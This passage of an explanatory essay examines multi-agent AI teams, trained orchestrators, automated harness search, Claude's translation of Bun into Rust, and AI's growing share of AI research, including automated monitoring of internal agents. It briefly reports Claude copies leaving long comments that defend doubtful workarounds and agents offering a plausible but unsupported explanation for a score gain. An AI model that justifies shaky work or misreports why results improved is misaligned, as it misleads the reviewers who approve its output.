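All of them had the same instructions and tools, and a team shared roughly the computing budget that the single agent had to itself. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the worst and best teams:

| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
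| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

With an orchestrator in charge, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One worker could read the news while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. The team had one agent look up the recipe, which took only a moment, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team then used part of its budget on unnecessary messages. Averaged over all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

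Kim and colleagues conclude that using a team of agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is reasonable because coordinating a team takes the same amount of work however few mistakes are left for it to fix. The pattern also held in 15 of 16 checks on the software and command-line tasks.

The 45% threshold is much less certain. It is calculated from the ratio of two estimates, 0.040 and 0.236, and the first could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155. The link between single-agent success and the effect of adding agents was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for having only six kinds of task. In some cases, adding agents helped even when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. OpenAI's models succeeded at 46.5% of the financial tasks alone and at 79% with an orchestrator.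 On office tasks, the debating team improved on a single-agent success rate of nearly 63%. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide than the threshold to whether adding agents will help.

The study has other limits. Its software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were told to work together but not trained to. In a smaller experiment on web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This may help explain how a model as small as the Conductor could direct GPT-5.

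Two AI companies took opposite positions on multi-agent systems in June 2025. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends several workers to search for different parts of an answer at once, and said that it did much better than a single agent on the company's own tests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build such teams. It argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that workers that cannot see each other's full records will make conflicting ones. For example, if two workers each write half of the depot's booking page, one might list prices with tax included while the other adds tax at the end, so customers would pay it twice even though each half works by itself.

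The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic's worker agents mostly gathered information, while Cognition was mainly concerned with agents writing code together. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, with teams of agents doing much better at financial analysis but worse at fixing software. A stronger objection to Anthropic's result is that its system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the benefit may have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it. The gains in financial analysis are better evidence for teams, since they appeared even with a matched budget.

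Adding more agents also costs more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build websites and other online services. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as agents were added. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because four agents using 100 tokens each would use fewer in total than eight using 80 each, and tokens per agent doesn't measure the software's quality.

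### What training adds

A model can be bad at delegating even when it is good at the task. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught an orchestrator to write short programs that assign work to frozen worker models. The orchestrator was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, first on 2,257 examples from a stronger model and then on 712 of those that a language model had judged well organised. The judge rejected examples in which the orchestrator gave a checker a hint about the expected answer, or failed to pass on a result that a later worker needed.

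The trained system answered 88.1% of 688 questions correctly, against 77.2% for the best alternative built on the same model. However, 200 of the questions called for searching the web, and the best alternative had no search tool. Separating the two groups changes the picture:

| System | 488 maths and science questions | 200 search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, answering alone | 81.4% | 47.5% |
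| Untrained model with web search | 73.6% | 77.5% |
| Untrained model, required to delegate | 73.6% | 81.5% |
| Untrained model, revising its own answers | 89.1% | 48.0% |
| Trained model, answering alone | 87.7% | 51.5% |
| Trained model, required to delegate | 90.0% | 83.5% |

On the maths and science questions, delegation lowered the untrained model's score by nearly 8 points and raised the trained model's by about 2. But a single untrained model that revised its own answers came within a point of the trained team. On the search questions, most of the improvement came from having a search tool, and the trained team scored 6 points higher than a single untrained agent with a search tool.

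The trained model did almost as well when it could choose whether to delegate, scoring 87.9% overall and answering 47% of the questions without any workers. Learning when to work alone may be as valuable as learning to run a team, since the losses that Kim and colleagues measured came from teams that could not choose. The results from Gao and colleagues do not settle this, because they did not test their strongest orchestrators alone. The only model they tested in both roles, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 by itself, but as an orchestrator it could also use other models.

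Orchestrators also differ in how much they decide before the work begins. The Conductor normally writes its whole plan first, while Kimi K2.5 and the system by Li and colleagues can change course as results arrive. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 650 business procedures to measure how much accuracy models lose by planning in advance. One version of each model wrote a complete workflow before seeing a specific case, and the other chose each step after seeing the result of the last. The study did not compare teams with single agents.

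Choosing step by step was more accurate for every model, but it took about 23 times as many calls to the model, and its advantage fell from 40.7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 with Claude Opus 5. Some of the researchers work at Workato, which sells software for automating business procedures and so has an interest in workflows that are cheap to run. The Conductor sees the question before it plans, so planning in advance probably reduces its accuracy by less than these figures suggest.

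Models that plan in advance can also recover some of the loss by revising their plans. When Liu and colleagues let models rewrite their workflows after seeing them run, accuracy rose by about 6 points on average. Nielsen and colleagues similarly let the Conductor name itself as a worker, so it could read the first result and write a new plan. Its average on three tests rose from 61.9 to 63.0, with less than twice as many calls. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the Conductor shifted work to Claude and Gemini in its second plan.

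## AI systems that design and connect other systems

An orchestrator such as Sakana's Conductor decides which model does what on a given task, but engineers still build the system it works in. AI systems have begun to do some of that building too, as Drexler expected when he forecast that AI would gradually automate AI development. At the depot, the engineers' work has six parts:

| Part of the work | Example |
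|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Working on failed deliveries this month instead of smudged labels |
| Splitting the task | Having one model read addresses and another predict times |
| Writing the connecting code | Sending the address to the time predictor and the times to the van rule |
| Setting trade-offs | Counting a failed delivery as 30 minutes of delay |
| Testing | Running the system on last month's parcels |
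| Accepting the result | Letting the system dispatch real vans |

Integration includes choosing small goals, such as which fault to work on next, because these affect what engineers build. It does not include choosing the system's overall goal, such as delivering parcels on time. So far, AI has taken over much more of the work of writing connecting code than of choosing goals.

### How much the connecting code can matter

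Changing a model's harness can affect results as much as using a better model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

During play, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

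| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both are at maximum effort. Effort made little difference with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

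The model still matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain from retaining reasoning and condensing conversations for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, and tripling that gives only about 23%. OpenAI may have tested Sol on different games, but a better harness alone probably could not have brought it close to Astra's score.

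People designed the features that the adapter uses, so the comparison shows how valuable connecting code can be but doesn't show that AI can write it. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote four programs, which found routes, handled combat, modelled the patrols and compared its predictions with what happened. People had built the harness for this test too, but Astra decided what programs the game needed and how they should fit together.

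### Searching for a better harness

Hu, Lu and Clune showed in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) that one model could design the system built around another. Their "meta agent" wrote each design as a program, tested it, added it to an archive and consulted that archive before writing the next. Its designs beat the best hand-made ones in the comparison by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a maths test.

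Later systems use the same basic loop of proposing, running, scoring and revising. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) sets it out as an algorithm:

1. A worker agent attempts a task with the current harness, starting from a clean environment.
2. An evaluator agent examines the record of the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and gives a score.
3. The software saves the harness if its score is the best so far.
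4. Another agent reads the history of earlier attempts and revises the best harness, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the depot uses a model to answer complaints, and with its current harness the model reaches the right outcome in 60 of 100 old cases. The evaluator finds that in 15 of the failures the model never looked up the delivery record. The revising agent changes the harness to fetch the record automatically, and the score rises to 72. The agent then adds a second model to check every refund. The score falls to 70, so the agent restores the previous version and tries something else.

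In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), the revising agent writes Python code that can intervene at any step, for example by giving feedback before the harness accepts a finished fix. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) keeps a pool of harnesses and revises ones that did best on at least one training task, even if their average score is poor. A harness that solves only the most unusual complaints may contain an idea that the one with the best average lacks.

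An experienced engineer might make some of the same changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a harness that such a search produced for AI research tasks. The harness includes instructions for agents to save each verified improvement, keep risky changes separate and restore their best version before they finish, so that a late mistake doesn't replace good work.

People still decide how the search works and how much it can change. *Scale and Selection* (2026) applied the method to agents that control robots. It started from a hand-written harness and ran for 30 rounds, and in each round the agent had to find one general fault and make one change to fix it. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model revises its own harness, but only through small edits that leave the overall control structure in place.

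### Results on unseen tasks

A harness can win such a search partly by luck. Suppose a search compares 30 equally good harnesses, each of which would solve half of all possible tasks. If it tries each one on 50 tasks and the results vary independently, the scores have a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7 percentage points

The best of the 30 will then score about 64% on average but solve only 50% of new tasks. A harness can also pick up tricks that work only on the practice tasks. This risk is greater in a search like the one in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, where the revising agent can read the correct fixes for those tasks.

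*Self-Harness* addresses the problem by testing each change on tasks held back from the search and accepting it only if it improves performance without making other results unacceptably worse. This is sensible, but the held-back tasks become less informative once the search has used them to choose among many changes. *SoL-Pi* (2026) keeps its final test separate from the search. It cites an evaluation of other methods that found limited gains on unseen tasks and warned that overlap between practice and test tasks can exaggerate improvements. Its own search looked for harnesses that use fewer tokens without doing worse, and it reports what it calls preliminary evidence that the improvements carry over to new tasks.

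Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmResearch*, give fuller results for a system that AI agents designed. In SwarmResearch, a directing agent called the Shepherd launches other agents, each of which tries to improve its own copy of a program. In one experiment, the program generated text with a large language model. It used speculative decoding, in which a cheaper process drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The agents practised on 30 tasks for about 12 hours, and the researchers then tested the result on 100 others:

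| Method | Speed relative to ordinary decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.00 | 65.8% |
| One long-running agent (autoresearch) | 1.80 | 65.8% |
| Agents with a shared memory (CORAL) | 2.26 | 58.4% |
| SwarmResearch | 4.58 | 60.6% |

The increase in speed carried over to new tasks. The agents started from a version that was already 1.68 times as fast as ordinary decoding, so they multiplied its speed by roughly 2.7. Most of that gain came from good engineering rather than invention. The most effective change was to process several requests together, which existing software already does. The ideas that the researchers could not find in earlier work performed poorly.

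### Who splits the work

The Shepherd decides how many agents should try a problem at once, which earlier solution each should start from, and whether an agent should begin with no history or inherit another's. It doesn't divide the problem into pieces, which is what an orchestrator usually does.

Engineers could settle some of this in advance, for example by always running 10 agents for 6 rounds. Virk and colleagues compared five fixed arrangements, ranging from 5 agents for 12 rounds to 30 agents for 2 rounds, with a simplified Shepherd on five problems, with 60 attempts at each problem. Shepherd beat the best fixed arrangement on four of the five. This was a demanding test because the best arrangement varied by problem, and engineers would not normally know it beforehand. The directing model was stronger than the agents, but it could only choose their starting points, not suggest ideas.

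On a wider set of 15 problems, the full SwarmResearch system did better than the rival system EvoX on 13 and CORAL on 10. The researchers ran each system only once per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. EvoX cost about half as much per problem as SwarmResearch. On the five problems from programming contests, SwarmResearch's ratings ranged from 1,304 to 2,543, while the best human entries all scored above 3,400.

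Without instructions to the contrary, the Shepherd told the other agents which ideas to pursue and eventually put them all on the leading approach, so the researchers also had to write instructions against both behaviours. They had already worked out that long-running agents tend to settle on one approach and then spend hours on small edits, and they designed the whole system to prevent this. The Shepherd can distribute the effort on a new problem without help, but within a system that reflects the researchers' judgement about what goes wrong.

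### Who sets the trade-offs

A search can find the available trade-offs, but someone still has to choose between them. Suppose it produces three harnesses for the depot's complaints model. One resolves 80% of cases using 10,000 tokens each, another resolves 84% using 30,000, and the last resolves 78% using 20,000. The search can discard the last one, because the first resolves more cases with fewer tokens. Whether four more percentage points are worth three times the tokens depends on how much an unresolved complaint costs the depot. Meta-Harness, one of the systems *SoL-Pi* surveys, similarly keeps a list of the best available trade-offs between performance and cost.

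The same question arose in the text-generation experiment. Virk and colleagues gave the agents the objective of increasing speed while preserving accuracy, but accuracy on the new tasks was 5.2 points lower than with ordinary decoding, mainly because more answers ran past a length limit. A company that runs a casual chatbot might accept the lower accuracy in exchange for much faster replies, but one that answers medical questions might not.

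The agents also found a less strict way of checking the drafted text. On the practice tasks, adding it to the final program increased speed by 9% but cut accuracy from 91.3% to 83.3%, so it was left out. The choice would have been much harder if accuracy had dropped by only one point, and the instruction to preserve accuracy would not have settled it.

### Testing and accepting a million lines of code

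Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so when Sumner describes Claude's work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he is describing his employer's product.

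Sumner made the main design decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the original structure, then spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should map to Rust. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner did not give the reviewing copies the translating copy's reasoning, because he thought that whoever writes code wants to see it accepted.

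He then watched the output and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. Early on, several copies working in the same place used version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, some copies left long comments defending doubtful workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

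No one could have read a million new lines carefully in that time, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests. These are written in a third language, so they work for either version, and they make more than a million checks on each of the three platforms he lists. When they all passed, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves that code out of the released program. If the code also does something the program needs, the translated version silently skips it.

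Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had used the port since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. Even if that estimate is too high, the saving is large. But the job suited AI unusually well, because the old program defined the right behaviour and the tests already existed. If the depot wanted a new dispatch system, somebody would first have to decide what it should do and how to tell whether it worked.

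### Who chooses the research question

AI systems have become good at research tasks that someone else has defined. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

AI agents have done less well on more open-ended tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete all the engineering and still not produce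 research that experts accept.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above.

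Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's share of a project, the index will be too high, and outsiders cannot check it. The definition also limits what the 26% can show, because at AL4 someone still chooses the task by writing the prompt. An AI system would identify the problem itself only at AL5, where it would also decide what work was needed and then develop, test and deploy a solution. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, none of the work Anthropic measured has reached that level.

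OpenAI made a similar distinction that month in *Research acceleration*. It said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities".

METR, an outside assessor, reached a compatible conclusion in November after studying AI development at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It found that human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

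Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Branwen's formula, if about 48% of the work stays as slow as before and the rest becomes 12 times as fast, the whole becomes 1.9 times as fast. This estimate is rough because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about the newest model, and benchmark scores do not measure the amount of work done. METR itself found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

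Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

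### Designing the integration and approving it

A company can say that a person is involved whether that person designed how the parts connect or only approved a design made by an AI system. One way to tell these roles apart is to ask what would have changed if the person had judged differently. A designer would have produced a different system, whereas an approver could only have kept the system out of use.

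By this test, Sumner designed the process that produced the new Bun and mostly approved the code that came out of it. Similarly, engineers who run a harness search choose the practice tasks, the score and the limits on what can change, then accept a harness they might never have thought of. Their judgement has a large effect on the result but no longer determines each connection.

Approval also takes people's time, which can run short. By June 2026, human review of code had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. As Raj reports, an automated monitor checks their actions before they take effect, and another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000,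 reach a person. The monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour rather than poor design, but a company whose staff reviewed AI's designs at that rate would be leaving nearly all of the approval to AI too.

Good reviewers also have to test an AI system's claims themselves. In Virk and colleagues' text-generation experiment, the agents made an unusual proposal to use a single random threshold for a whole sequence of drafted tokens instead of a separate one for each. Performance had improved in one run, and the agents gave a plausible explanation, that the large model was accepting more of the draft. The researchers collected data on how much it accepted, repeated the test with other random seeds and found no support for the claim. Someone who had looked only at the score and the explanation would probably have approved the proposal.
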